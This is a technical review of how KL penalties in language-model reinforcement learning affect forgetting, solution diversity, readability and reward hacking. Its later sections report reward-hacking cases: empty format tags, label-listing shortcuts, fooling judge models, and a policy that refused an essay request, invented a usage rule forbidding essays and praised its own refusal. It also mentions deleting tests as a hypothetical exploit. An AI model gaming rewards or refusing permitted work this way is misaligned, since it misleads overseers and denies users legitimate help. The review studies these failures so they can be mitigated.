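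Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β to keep the measured divergence near a chosen target. When the divergence is high, ProRL and RPG instead replace the reference model with a newer policy. This lowers the measured divergence, but the policy is still just as far from the original model.

### What such a weak penalty protects

If the objective sums divergence over the whole response, instead of averaging it as GRPO does, it takes 10,000 nats of divergence to cancel the reward for one correct answer at β = 0.0001. Over an 8,000-token response, that is 1.25 nats per token, enough that the policy would write almost nothing the way the reference would. The penalty therefore can't keep a policy close to its reference when moving away consistently increases the reward.

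Even a tiny KL penalty can determine how the policy divides its probability among strategies that earn the same reward. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reaches this conclusion by analysing training with very small steps and a penalty coefficient that approaches zero without reaching it. With no penalty, the policy collapses to the valid strategies that were most probable at the start.

That analysis uses the initial model as a fixed reference. Suppose the initial model divides its correct solutions 60:30:10 among three methods, and the policy shifts to 90:9:1 during the first period. A fixed reference means the penalty keeps pulling the policy towards 60:30:10. If the developer instead moves the reference to the current policy, the penalty pulls towards 90:9:1 and no longer helps recover the two methods that have become rare.

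The direction of the divergence also limits what the penalty preserves. *ARMOR* (2026) examines the later phase of training, when scores begin to decline, and uses the best model so far as the reference. A reverse KL penalty still let the policy drop valid ways of reasoning, because it penalizes omissions so lightly. A policy that keeps only one of ten equally likely solution methods has a reverse KL divergence of ln 10, or 2.3 nats. At β = 0.0001, the penalty is only 0.00023. Forward KL for the same policy would be infinite. GRPO's k3 term may preserve more of these methods because its gradient at each token is that of forward KL.

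*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes keeping the reference frozen but comparing the two models only on correct responses. If Z is the policy's success rate, and the plus signs mean "given that the response is correct", the objective is essentially

$$J(\pi)=Z_\pi-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{+}\,\|\,\pi^{+}\big).$$

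Raising the success rate incurs no penalty as long as the policy keeps the reference's mix of correct solutions. This penalty therefore avoids the conflict that leads developers to move the reference. It also uses forward KL, which heavily penalizes dropping a solution method. However, it requires sampling responses from the reference and works only for problems where at least one of them is correct. If the reference solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight responses contains a correct one only about 8% of the time.

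A small penalty with a moving reference slows the policy's change, which can prevent sudden collapses, but it doesn't limit the total change. How much of the original model survives depends largely on when developers move the reference and which checkpoint they choose. DeepSeek moved the reference on a fixed schedule. In ProRL's first version, the researchers consulted validation scores on competition mathematics, programming, science questions, instruction following and one logic puzzle. If the policy had lost an ability that these tests didn't measure, the new reference would have lost it too.

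## Effects on general ability, diversity and readable reasoning

A model's mathematics scores can rise while it loses general knowledge, settles on one way of solving each problem, or starts to write reasoning that people can't follow. The starting model had the knowledge and variety, and usually wrote readable prose, so a penalty on distance from it might limit all three losses.

### General ability

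In *APO*, Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested the first of these on Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model that accepts images and text. They trained it with GRPO on 20,000 questions, many about diagrams, charts and geometry, and rewarded correct answers and correct formatting. The table shows accuracy on two sets of illustrated mathematics problems.

| Training | MathVista | MathVerse |
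|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 35.0% |
| GRPO with the KL penalty | 60.5% | 37.5% |
| GRPO without it | 64.1% | 38.9% |
| GRPO with a weaker penalty on hard questions | 66.1% | 40.1% |

The model trained without the penalty learned faster and stayed ahead for most of the run. But its MathVista score later fell while the penalized model's kept rising, so the size of the lead depends on when training stops. The penalized model consistently scored higher on general questions about images. Hong and colleagues show this difference only in a plot and don't state the penalty coefficient β, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. They attribute the later decline in the MathVista score to forgetting, but overfitting to the 20,000 training questions could also explain it.

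The last row of the table comes from their own method, which multiplies β by

$$f(d)=1-e^{\,e(d-1)}$$

for each correct response, where d is the share of the group's responses that are wrong. If seven of eight responses are correct, β keeps 91% of its value. If only one is correct, β keeps 29%. This version outperformed both ordinary runs, which suggests that much of the penalty's cost came from holding back correct answers to questions the reference model rarely solved. With an added penalty for long wrong answers, the trained model also improved on a general test, MMMU, from 47.6% to 48.9%.

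Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a much smaller effect in text-only models. They trained four instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each on one task (following instructions, general knowledge or Countdown number puzzles). They then measured the average drop in accuracy on the other tasks, MATH and two safety tests. Setting β to zero instead of 0.05 left the balance between gains and losses about the same, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. The small effect wasn't due to an unusually weak penalty, since 0.05 is larger than the coefficient in most reasoning recipes.

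### Forgetting compared with supervised fine-tuning

*Retaining by Doing* mainly compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given responses. For a similar gain on the new task, supervised fine-tuning reduced performance on other tasks much more, even when the responses were correct and the model itself had written them before training.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found the same pattern with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with different settings, and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. Scores on those benchmarks hardly changed as the new skill improved with GRPO, but with supervised fine-tuning even small gains in mathematics came with a sharp drop.

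They also measured each trained model's forward KL divergence from the starting model on the new task. The GRPO models had diverged much less at the same or better accuracy. A quadratic function of this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small experiment with image labels.

The image experiment helps explain why. A network had to show whether a handwritten digit was even or odd by answering with any digit of the same parity, so many different sets of labels were perfectly accurate. Supervised fine-tuning copied the arbitrary labels the researchers supplied, while reinforcement learning sampled labels from the network itself and reinforced correct ones it already tended to give. When the researchers supplied the set of perfect labels closest to the original network's choices, supervised fine-tuning forgot even less than reinforcement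 learning did. The distance the network moved from its original choices therefore predicted forgetting better than the training method did.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, measures how much training changes individual token choices. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence that can't exceed 0.69 nats. When the researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO without a KL penalty, the divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of token positions in answers to AIME problems. For a SimpleRL model, it was close to zero at more than 98% of positions, but that model's training differed from DAPO in clipping as well as in the KL term. Supervised fine-tuning changed far more positions than DAPO.

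These results count against the idea that removing the penalty lets a policy drift without limit, but 17% of an 8,000-token response is still 1,360 tokens. A model trained with reinforcement learning can forget less than one trained with supervised fine-tuning and still forget something, as the model in *APO* apparently did. Chen and colleagues trained for only two passes over their data, so their result may not hold for runs of several thousand steps.

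### Why reverse KL tolerates lost solutions

A model can keep its general knowledge and still lose variety in its solutions. Suppose the reference model uses two valid methods equally often, and training makes the second one rare. The two directions of KL divergence respond very differently:

| Policy's use of the second method | Reverse KL, nats | Forward KL, nats |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
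| 10% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 0.01% | 0.69 | 3.91 |
| 0.0001% | 0.69 | 6.21 |

If the reference model uses two methods equally often and the policy abandons one, the abandoned method drops out of the reverse KL average. The surviving method's probability has at most doubled, which adds at most ln 2, or about 0.69, to the reverse KL. In the forward KL average, the abandoned method keeps half the weight however rare it becomes.

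At β = 0.001, the KL penalty for losing the second method is therefore at most 0.0007 in reward. If the first method succeeds 99% of the time and the second 97%, dropping the second raises the success rate from 98% to 99%, a gain of 0.01. The ideal policy would keep the second method's correct solutions and drop only its mistakes, but a network may not be able to separate them. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general argument that when a model can't represent the ideal policy, a small β favours collapse, because as β shrinks, any gain in correctness eventually outweighs the penalty for moving away from the reference.

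*ARMOR* measured forward and reverse KL in a real training run. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until its AIME 2024 score peaked. They then continued training from that checkpoint, using it as the reference model and setting β to 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 1. After 100 more steps, larger values of β had greatly reduced reverse KL but had a much weaker effect on forward KL. Values up to 0.1 only delayed the decline in the AIME score. With β at 1, the score stayed stable but stopped improving.

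The researchers blame reverse KL because it only weakly penalizes a model for losing solutions. But their main runs used GRPO's k3 estimate, whose gradient at each token is that of forward KL. They got similar results with k2, which has the reverse KL gradient, so the difference between the two gradients can't be the whole explanation.

This is probably because both estimates use responses from the policy. Suppose the policy chooses the second method once in 1,000 attempts. In the k3 gradient, 99.9% of the average pull back towards the reference comes from those rare attempts, but only 1.6% of groups of 16 responses contain one. The estimate of the forward KL gradient is right on average, but most updates include very little of that pull.

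*ARMOR* addressed this by adding a correct response from the reference model to every group and adjusting the probability ratio to account for the mixture. After 200 more steps, the AIME 2024 score rose from 37.1% to 43.0%. The share of problems the model solved in at least one of 16 attempts, averaged over three mathematics tests, rose from 60.5% to 62.3%. Scores on general science and knowledge tests also rose, by 4.2 and 2.1 points. With a different training algorithm, however, the general scores fell by 1 to 2 points.

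### Whether the standard penalty preserves variety

*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared training with no KL penalty, with a reverse KL penalty and with a forward KL penalty. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries, then tested it on the training task (Bird), a related query task (Spider) and six sets of mathematics problems. When a model has several attempts at each problem, it gets credit if any of them is correct, so a model that gives more varied answers has an advantage.

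| Model | Bird, 1 attempt | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics, 8 to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| DAPO, no penalty | 60.0% | 69.0% | 76.7% | 52.6% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |

On Bird, the reverse KL penalty recovered more than half of the 7.3 points that GRPO had lost with 16 attempts. It made no difference on Spider and lowered the mathematics average by 3.9 points. The results on Bird, the task the model trained on, contradict Li and colleagues' conclusion that reverse KL speeds up the loss of variety. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics instead, the averages with several attempts were 67.7% for GRPO without a penalty, 68.0% with reverse KL and 70.4% with forward KL, all above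 the original model's 65.4%.

Besides changing the direction of the divergence, their forward KL method treats easy and hard questions differently. Before training, the team sampled eight responses to each question from the initial model. If enough were correct, usually at least six for Llama, they used the question only to keep one of those correct responses likely. They trained on the other questions with a reward and no penalty. The method therefore combines reinforcement learning with practice on old correct answers, and that practice may explain the benefit better than the choice of divergence does.

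GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the direction matters less than the policy the objective favours. For two responses, the ideal policy under reverse KL has the probability ratio

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\,e^{(R(y_1)-R(y_2))/\beta}.$$

If both earn the same reward, the last factor is 1 and the reference's ratio is unchanged at every β. GX-Chen and colleagues show that forward KL has the same property. If the rewards differ, a smaller β increases the effect on the ratio. A bonus of 0.1, the size of Mistral's reward for consistent language, multiplies the ratio by 12 at β = 0.04 and by more than 10⁴³ at β = 0.001.

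The two papers partly disagree about what preserving diversity means. Li and colleagues want to keep the solutions the initial model could already find, while GX-Chen and colleagues want all good solutions to be about equally likely, which the penalty was never designed to achieve. They disagree more directly about why diversity is lost. Li and colleagues blame the direction of the divergence, and GX-Chen and colleagues blame small coefficients, unequal rewards and an uneven reference. The revised ICLR 2026 abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* gives the type of penalty a larger role, because the type affects both the ideal policy and the divergence that training minimizes.

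GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy keeps the penalty but changes the reward. They choose the good response z that the reference finds most likely, and give every other good response y the reward

$$R(z)+\beta\ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

The second term cancels the effect of the reference model's probabilities, so the ideal policy makes all good responses equally likely. They report better quality and more variety in language models and in models that generate molecules. For long reasoning, however, the bonus would reward unusual wording as well as unusual methods, because both make a response less likely under the reference model.

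### How variety disappears without a penalty

Without a penalty, training can end up with only one of several equally rewarded solutions. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which every solution has its own adjustable score, z. If P is the total probability of correct solutions, the average update raises the score of a correct solution c in proportion to

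$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial z_c}=\pi_c(1-P).$$

A solution that is already more likely therefore gains faster. Suppose the starting model writes correct solution A 6% of the time, correct solution B 3% of the time, and a single wrong answer otherwise. Solving the equations gives the following ratios:

| Success rate | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|
| 9% | 2 to 1 |
| 50% | 3.9 to 1 |
| 90% | 9.3 to 1 |
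| 99% | 28 to 1 |

As the success rate approaches 100%, B disappears. The penalized objective's optimum would keep the ratio at 2 to 1, so removing the penalty does cause the loss of B in this model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes collapse to the objective of maximizing average reward, and describes the KL penalty as an opposing force that needs careful tuning. The simplified model leaves out shared parameters and clipping, so it can't predict how fast a language model would lose solutions.

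*SAGE* (2026), summarizing earlier work, concludes that weakening the KL penalty can widen the range of problems a model solves when given many attempts, though it often makes training less stable. The mathematics results after query training are consistent with this conclusion, but the Bird results suggest the opposite.

### Readable reasoning

The comparisons of general ability and diversity above score answers from one or many attempts, so they don't show whether people can follow the reasoning. To isolate the penalty's effect on readability, researchers would have to train the same model with and without it, then count language switches and invented words or ask readers to judge the text.

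Individual runs can't replace such a comparison. Mistral's model mixed languages when trained without a penalty, but DeepSeek's researchers reported the same problem in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which they trained with a small penalty. Baronio and colleagues tested a penalty, but they tracked reward and stability, not readability.

A rough calculation suggests that small coefficients would do little against language mixing. Suppose that, at one point in an English solution, the reference model gives a Chinese word a probability of 0.1% and the policy gives it 10%. The reverse KL divergence there is 0.37 nats. Twenty such positions add 7.3 nats. If the penalty is summed over the response, this lowers the reward by 0.29 at β = 0.04 but by only 0.007 at β = 0.001. Mistral's language reward of 0.1 is about 14 times the penalty at β = 0.001. The language reward also works when the reference model itself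 mixes languages, whereas a KL penalty would preserve the mixing.

*Sparse but Critical* offers some indirect evidence on odd vocabulary. Where training changed a token choice substantially, it mostly shifted probability among words that were already likely under the base model, so new vocabulary was not the main effect of training in those models. But these results are averages over mathematics answers, and an occasional foreign word or a few unreadable passages might barely affect them.

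### Which losses the penalty would have prevented

The best evidence that removing the penalty causes a loss is the lower general scores in *APO*, followed by the smaller range of solutions on Bird. Each result comes from a single model family, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the drop in general scores may not apply to most text-only models. A developer worried about general ability should therefore test it directly before assuming that β = 0 will damage it.

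The standard KL penalty worsened the loss of mathematical ability after query training. In *ARMOR*, no coefficient that still allowed learning would have prevented the late decline. Training on correct responses from an earlier model worked better in both cases. It is still unclear how dropping the penalty affects readability, or how it affects general ability in text-only runs of several thousand steps.

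## Whether the penalty protects against reward hacking

Ziegler and colleagues got gibberish when they trained without the KL penalty, which shows that the penalty can prevent some exploits. Their result doesn't show whether a policy trained with the penalty does better on what the developer cares about or has only learned less.

### Learned rewards with an independent check

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, separated these possibilities. Human judgments were too expensive to collect, so they replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90% of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then used PPO to train a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters on a proxy's scores, while the gold model scored the policy's responses separately.

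As training went on, the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curve was close to

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d),$$

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. This curve peaks at d = e^(a/b−1) and is back at its starting value when d is e times as large. Since divergence is the square of d, a policy whose gold score peaks at 10 nats would have lost the whole gain by about 74 nats. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later work found a similar rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a reward model.

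Gao and colleagues ran most of these experiments without a KL penalty. When they added the penalty to the reward at several strengths, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but not a higher gold score. The penalty only made the gold score level off sooner, an effect they compare to early stopping. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to other training settings.

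Early stopping can still be useful, because a policy held at 10 nats never reaches 74. But a developer has to choose β before knowing where the peak is, and a developer who can measure the peak could stop training there instead.

The experiments also show that divergence is a poor measure of how hard a policy has optimized its reward. Sampling 60,000 responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy score gives a divergence of only 10 nats, while reinforcement learning needed far more for a similar effect. Gao and colleagues point out that a well-targeted change could substantially alter a policy's behaviour with only a small KL divergence.

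### Large errors at a small divergence

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved an extreme version of this. They treat a response's score as its true quality plus an error, and ask how often the error is very large. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t, as it does for financial returns.

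Their proof constructs a policy that copies the reference, except that it raises the total probability of scores above a threshold t to c/t. Those responses score at least t, so they add about c to the average, however high the threshold is. If the reference exceeds t with probability q, the KL divergence is approximately

$$\frac{c}{t}\ln\frac{c}{t\,q}.$$

The table gives the exact divergence for c = 10, with one heavy tail and one light tail.

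| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | Divergence if q = 1/t³ (heavy) | Divergence if q = e^(−t) (light) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 nats | 10.0 nats |

The average score rises by at least 10 in every row. With the heavy tail, the divergence shrinks towards zero, so a KL penalty hardly discourages the change. If true quality is light-tailed, its average stays close to the reference policy's at such small divergences, so the policy gets a high score but is hardly better than before.

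The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues expect that in practice the score and the divergence would more likely grow together. They also prove that if error and quality are light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the optimal policy's true quality without limit.

Scores from two open reward models were consistent with light tails. A search for token sequences that fool one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, found a best score of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. The Llama model used as the reference gave that sequence a log-probability of −1,340, so a policy that always wrote it would have a KL divergence of 1,340 nats from the reference. The penalty would be 54 at β = 0.04 but only 1.34 at β = 0.001, which is less than the 1.9 points gained.

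Light tails don't explain away the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors depend on quality, because responses with large errors may have features that people dislike. They conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect learned rewards succeeds.

### Five coefficients with a judge model

A bounded reward can't have a heavy tail, but a policy can still exploit it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the gold-and-proxy design with newer models. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to predict the 0-to-9 scores that a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, gave to responses. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on the smaller judge's scores and used the stronger judge to assess its answers to 1,000 held-out instructions.

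The team compared β = 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Reward hacking was similar at every value, with the training judge giving higher scores while the stronger judge gave lower ones. The team writes that policies reached high training rewards when β was "larger than 0.01", but a stronger penalty would normally hold the training reward down, so they may have meant "smaller".

The placement of the penalty may explain part of the result. If the team used GRPO's usual k3 estimate, the penalty's pull on tokens that had become more likely couldn't exceed its coefficient, β, so even the largest coefficient restrained new behaviour only weakly. A stronger penalty might have prevented the hacking, though perhaps only by preventing most of the learning as well. But Gao and colleagues put their penalty in the reward, where its pull has no such limit, and they found no gain at a given divergence either.

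The same project shows that reward hacking can also earn high scores from an independent judge. When the training judges reasoned before scoring, the policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b rose too, slowly at first and then sharply after 700 to 1,000 steps. Manual inspection of the Llama policy's responses revealed a trick. When asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, the policy refused, invented a usage rule that forbade essays, and added a note praising the refusal as correct. This policy scored about 90% against Gemini 2.0 Flash on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested the penalty only with judges that did not reason, so it is unclear whether the penalty would have prevented this trick.

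### What verifiers get wrong

A verifier that returns 1 or 0 rules out the heavy-tailed case. By Pinsker's inequality, a policy that diverges from the reference model by K nats can raise its acceptance rate by at most √(K/2), so 0.02 nats allow a gain of at most 0.1. But the policy can still hack the reward without extreme scores, by giving wrong responses that the verifier accepts.

Documented failures include the following:

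- **Weak tests.** Code can pass every available test and fail on inputs that the tests leave out.
- **Incomplete checks.** In one task, a model had to infer a general rule from labeled examples. Trained models often skipped the rule and listed the label of each example, which the verifier accepted because it checked only the labels.
- **Rewarded formats.** The model in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* earned a reward for describing what it observed before answering. Some responses satisfied the format check with an empty pair of tags. The researchers added a reward for length, and some responses then contained extra tags without any useful reasoning.
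- **Answer matching by a model.** Ackermann and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics, with a larger one as the judge. The judge had the correct answers, but the policy still learned to fool it and its true accuracy collapsed.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026), the source of the first two examples, analyses how such errors grow. If the verifier accepts 50% of responses and a tenth of those are wrong, accuracy is 45%. If acceptance then rises to 60% but the share of accepted responses that are wrong rises to 30%, the reward goes up by ten points while accuracy falls to 42%.

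Let p be the acceptance rate and q the share of accepted responses that are hacks. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct, hacked and rejected responses. With very small training steps, the log-odds of a hack among accepted responses change at the rate

$$p(1-p)\Big[(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2\Big].$$

The first term is positive when the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct responses. It can also be negative, in which case it may limit the hacks. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so hacks reinforce themselves as they become common.

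Random verifier errors are less dangerous than systematic ones. If a verifier flips 20% of its verdicts at random, a correct response still receives an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.2, so training still favours correctness. But a type of wrong response that always passes receives the full reward every time. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites one line of work in which training was robust to verifier noise of up to 20%, and another in which systematic errors delayed, stalled or collapsed training. In its own experiments, hacking increased as a trick worked on more prompts. This effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model, which connects hacking to shared parameters.

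It also matters whether a verifier is too lenient or too strict. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained policies on deliberately degraded verifiers, using tasks where the true reward could be computed exactly. As error in selecting responses increased, damage rose 2.3 times as steeply with lenient verifiers as with strict ones. A strict verifier only withholds some rewards, while a lenient one gives undeserved rewards that the policy can learn to exploit.

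### Exploits that the reference rarely writes

A KL penalty is most likely to help against exploits that the reference model rarely produces. Suppose the reference model solves a problem correctly in 1% of its responses and, in 0.01%, uses a trick that the verifier also accepts. Both earn the same reward, so the optimal policy under the penalty keeps their 100-to-1 ratio, and the trick makes up about 1% of accepted responses. Without the penalty (β = 0), a policy that always uses the trick earns as much reward as one that always solves the problem correctly, so both are optimal.

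Switching entirely from correct solutions to the trick adds ln 100, or 4.6 nats, of divergence. The extra penalty is 0.18 at β = 0.04 and 0.005 at β = 0.001. If honest attempts still fail 5% of the time and the trick never fails, switching gains 0.05 in reward, which only the larger penalty would outweigh. Many reasoning recipes that kept a penalty use a β of 0.001 or less.

Removing the penalty doesn't always favor reward hacking. In the simplified model of solution collapse, where the more common solution displaces the other, a rare hack would disappear without a penalty but keep its share with one. The outcome is different for language models, which share parameters across prompts, when one hack works on almost every prompt and correct answers vary from prompt to prompt.

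A strict limit on divergence from the reference model would not separate hacks from correct answers either. If the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time, training the model to solve it every time requires a divergence of 4.6 nats. A limit that high would also let a trick that the reference model produces once in 100,000 attempts rise to 46% of attempts. A limit of 0.1 nats would keep the trick below 2%, but correct answers could then rise only from 1% to about 8%.

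Moya and colleagues argue that if the only feedback comes from the verifier, the training record has the same distribution whether or not some accepted responses are wrong. No method that uses this record alone can therefore guarantee fewer hacks without ever reducing correct responses. They apply the result to regularization too, since a KL penalty uses only the policy, its reference and the verifier. A reference that rarely hacks can still contain useful information, but the training record cannot confirm that it rarely hacks.

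The case for the penalty is even weaker with GRPO's k3 term. An exploit typically consists of tokens that were rare under the reference model and have become common, and k3's pull toward the reference levels off for such tokens. The term may slow the first appearance of an exploit, but it does little to suppress one that is steadily rewarded. In the spatial-reasoning work, the empty tags appeared with β = 0.0001, the setting that had prevented training from collapsing.

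Evidence on whether the KL penalty prevents reward hacking is mostly indirect. Teams that compared runs with and without the penalty, such as Hu and colleagues and He and colleagues, measured accuracy rather than how often the policy fooled its verifier. A direct test would vary the penalty's coefficient, β, and have people or a stricter program check the responses the verifier accepted.

Ackermann and colleagues come closest. They compared a KL penalty with gradient regularization, which replaces the penalized objective by

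$$J(\pi_\theta)-\gamma\,\lVert\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta)\rVert^2,$$

where J is the expected reward and γ sets the strength. Like resetting the reference model, this favours flat regions. They report that their method outperformed the penalty with learned, rule-based and judge rewards. In mathematics with a rule-based reward, it kept the model from concentrating too much on the format, and in the judge task it prevented hacking. A penalty could do worse than this method and still reduce hacking compared with no restraint. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover flat regions where the reward is wrong, and a trick that works reliably might well lie in one.

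### Measuring divergence over states

Another alternative keeps the reference policy but measures distance from it differently. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares the two policies' occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. A penalty on single actions can miss a large change in outcomes. In a programming task, for example, a short command that deletes the tests may add little divergence even though it changes everything that follows.

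The method assumes that the training reward and the true reward have a correlation of r under the reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on it, defines hacking as ending up with a lower true reward than the reference. If both rewards have a standard deviation of 1 under the reference, the gain in true reward is at least

$$\frac{1}{r}\Big[\Delta_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big],$$

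where Δ_proxy is the gain in training reward and χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. The penalty disappears if the correlation is perfect and grows as it weakens.

The chi-squared divergence also responds much more strongly than KL to rare, extreme changes. In the heavy-tailed example with a threshold of 1,000, the KL divergence is 0.15 nats and the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000. Kwa and colleagues stress that measuring KL over states would not be enough, because their theorem applies there too.

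For a model that writes a single answer, the state is the prompt and the text so far, so moving from actions to states changes little. The change should matter more for models that use tools or edit files. The guarantee also depends on r, which a developer can estimate only by measuring the true reward on some of the reference model's responses.

Moya and colleagues use the same kind of information more directly. Their correction uses labels from audits, in which someone determines whether a response the verifier accepted is correct. In their language-model experiment, the verifier's reward rose while correctness fell, and the correction reversed the decline. Audits cost more than a reference model, but they show whether responses are correct, which the penalty does not measure.

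### Coefficients with learned and rule-based rewards

Developers who use imperfect rewards have often chosen larger KL coefficients. For example, *ReviewGuard* (Rasool, Huang and colleagues, 2026) set β to 0.1 "to prevent over-optimization" when training a 7-billion-parameter model to rate scientific papers, with a reward based on how closely each rating matched the paper's later citation count.

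| Work | Reward | Place of the penalty | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | Learned from human choices | Reward | 0.03 or 0.1 |
| Shao and colleagues, first GRPO run | Learned | Loss | 0.04 |
| Gao and colleagues | Learned from a larger reward model | Reward | 0, except when testing the penalty |
| Rasool and colleagues | Later citations | Loss | 0.1 |
| Liu, Yu and colleagues | Judge model | Loss | 0 by default |
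| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Rules | Loss | 0.001 |
| *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* | Rules | Loss | 0.0001 |
| DAPO | Rules | None | No KL term |

These numbers are only roughly comparable, because the papers differ in the scale of the reward and in where the penalty is applied. Gao and colleagues also wanted to observe over-optimization, so they weren't recommending zero for a finished model. Liu, Yu and colleagues set β to zero because the penalty had not improved their results.

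Ackermann and colleagues name GLM-4.5 and Olmo among recent models whose developers dropped the penalty for rule-based rewards, but warn that dropping it with a learned reward or a judge risks reward hacking. That risk is real, but a GRPO penalty as large as 0.1 didn't remove it in the judge experiment.
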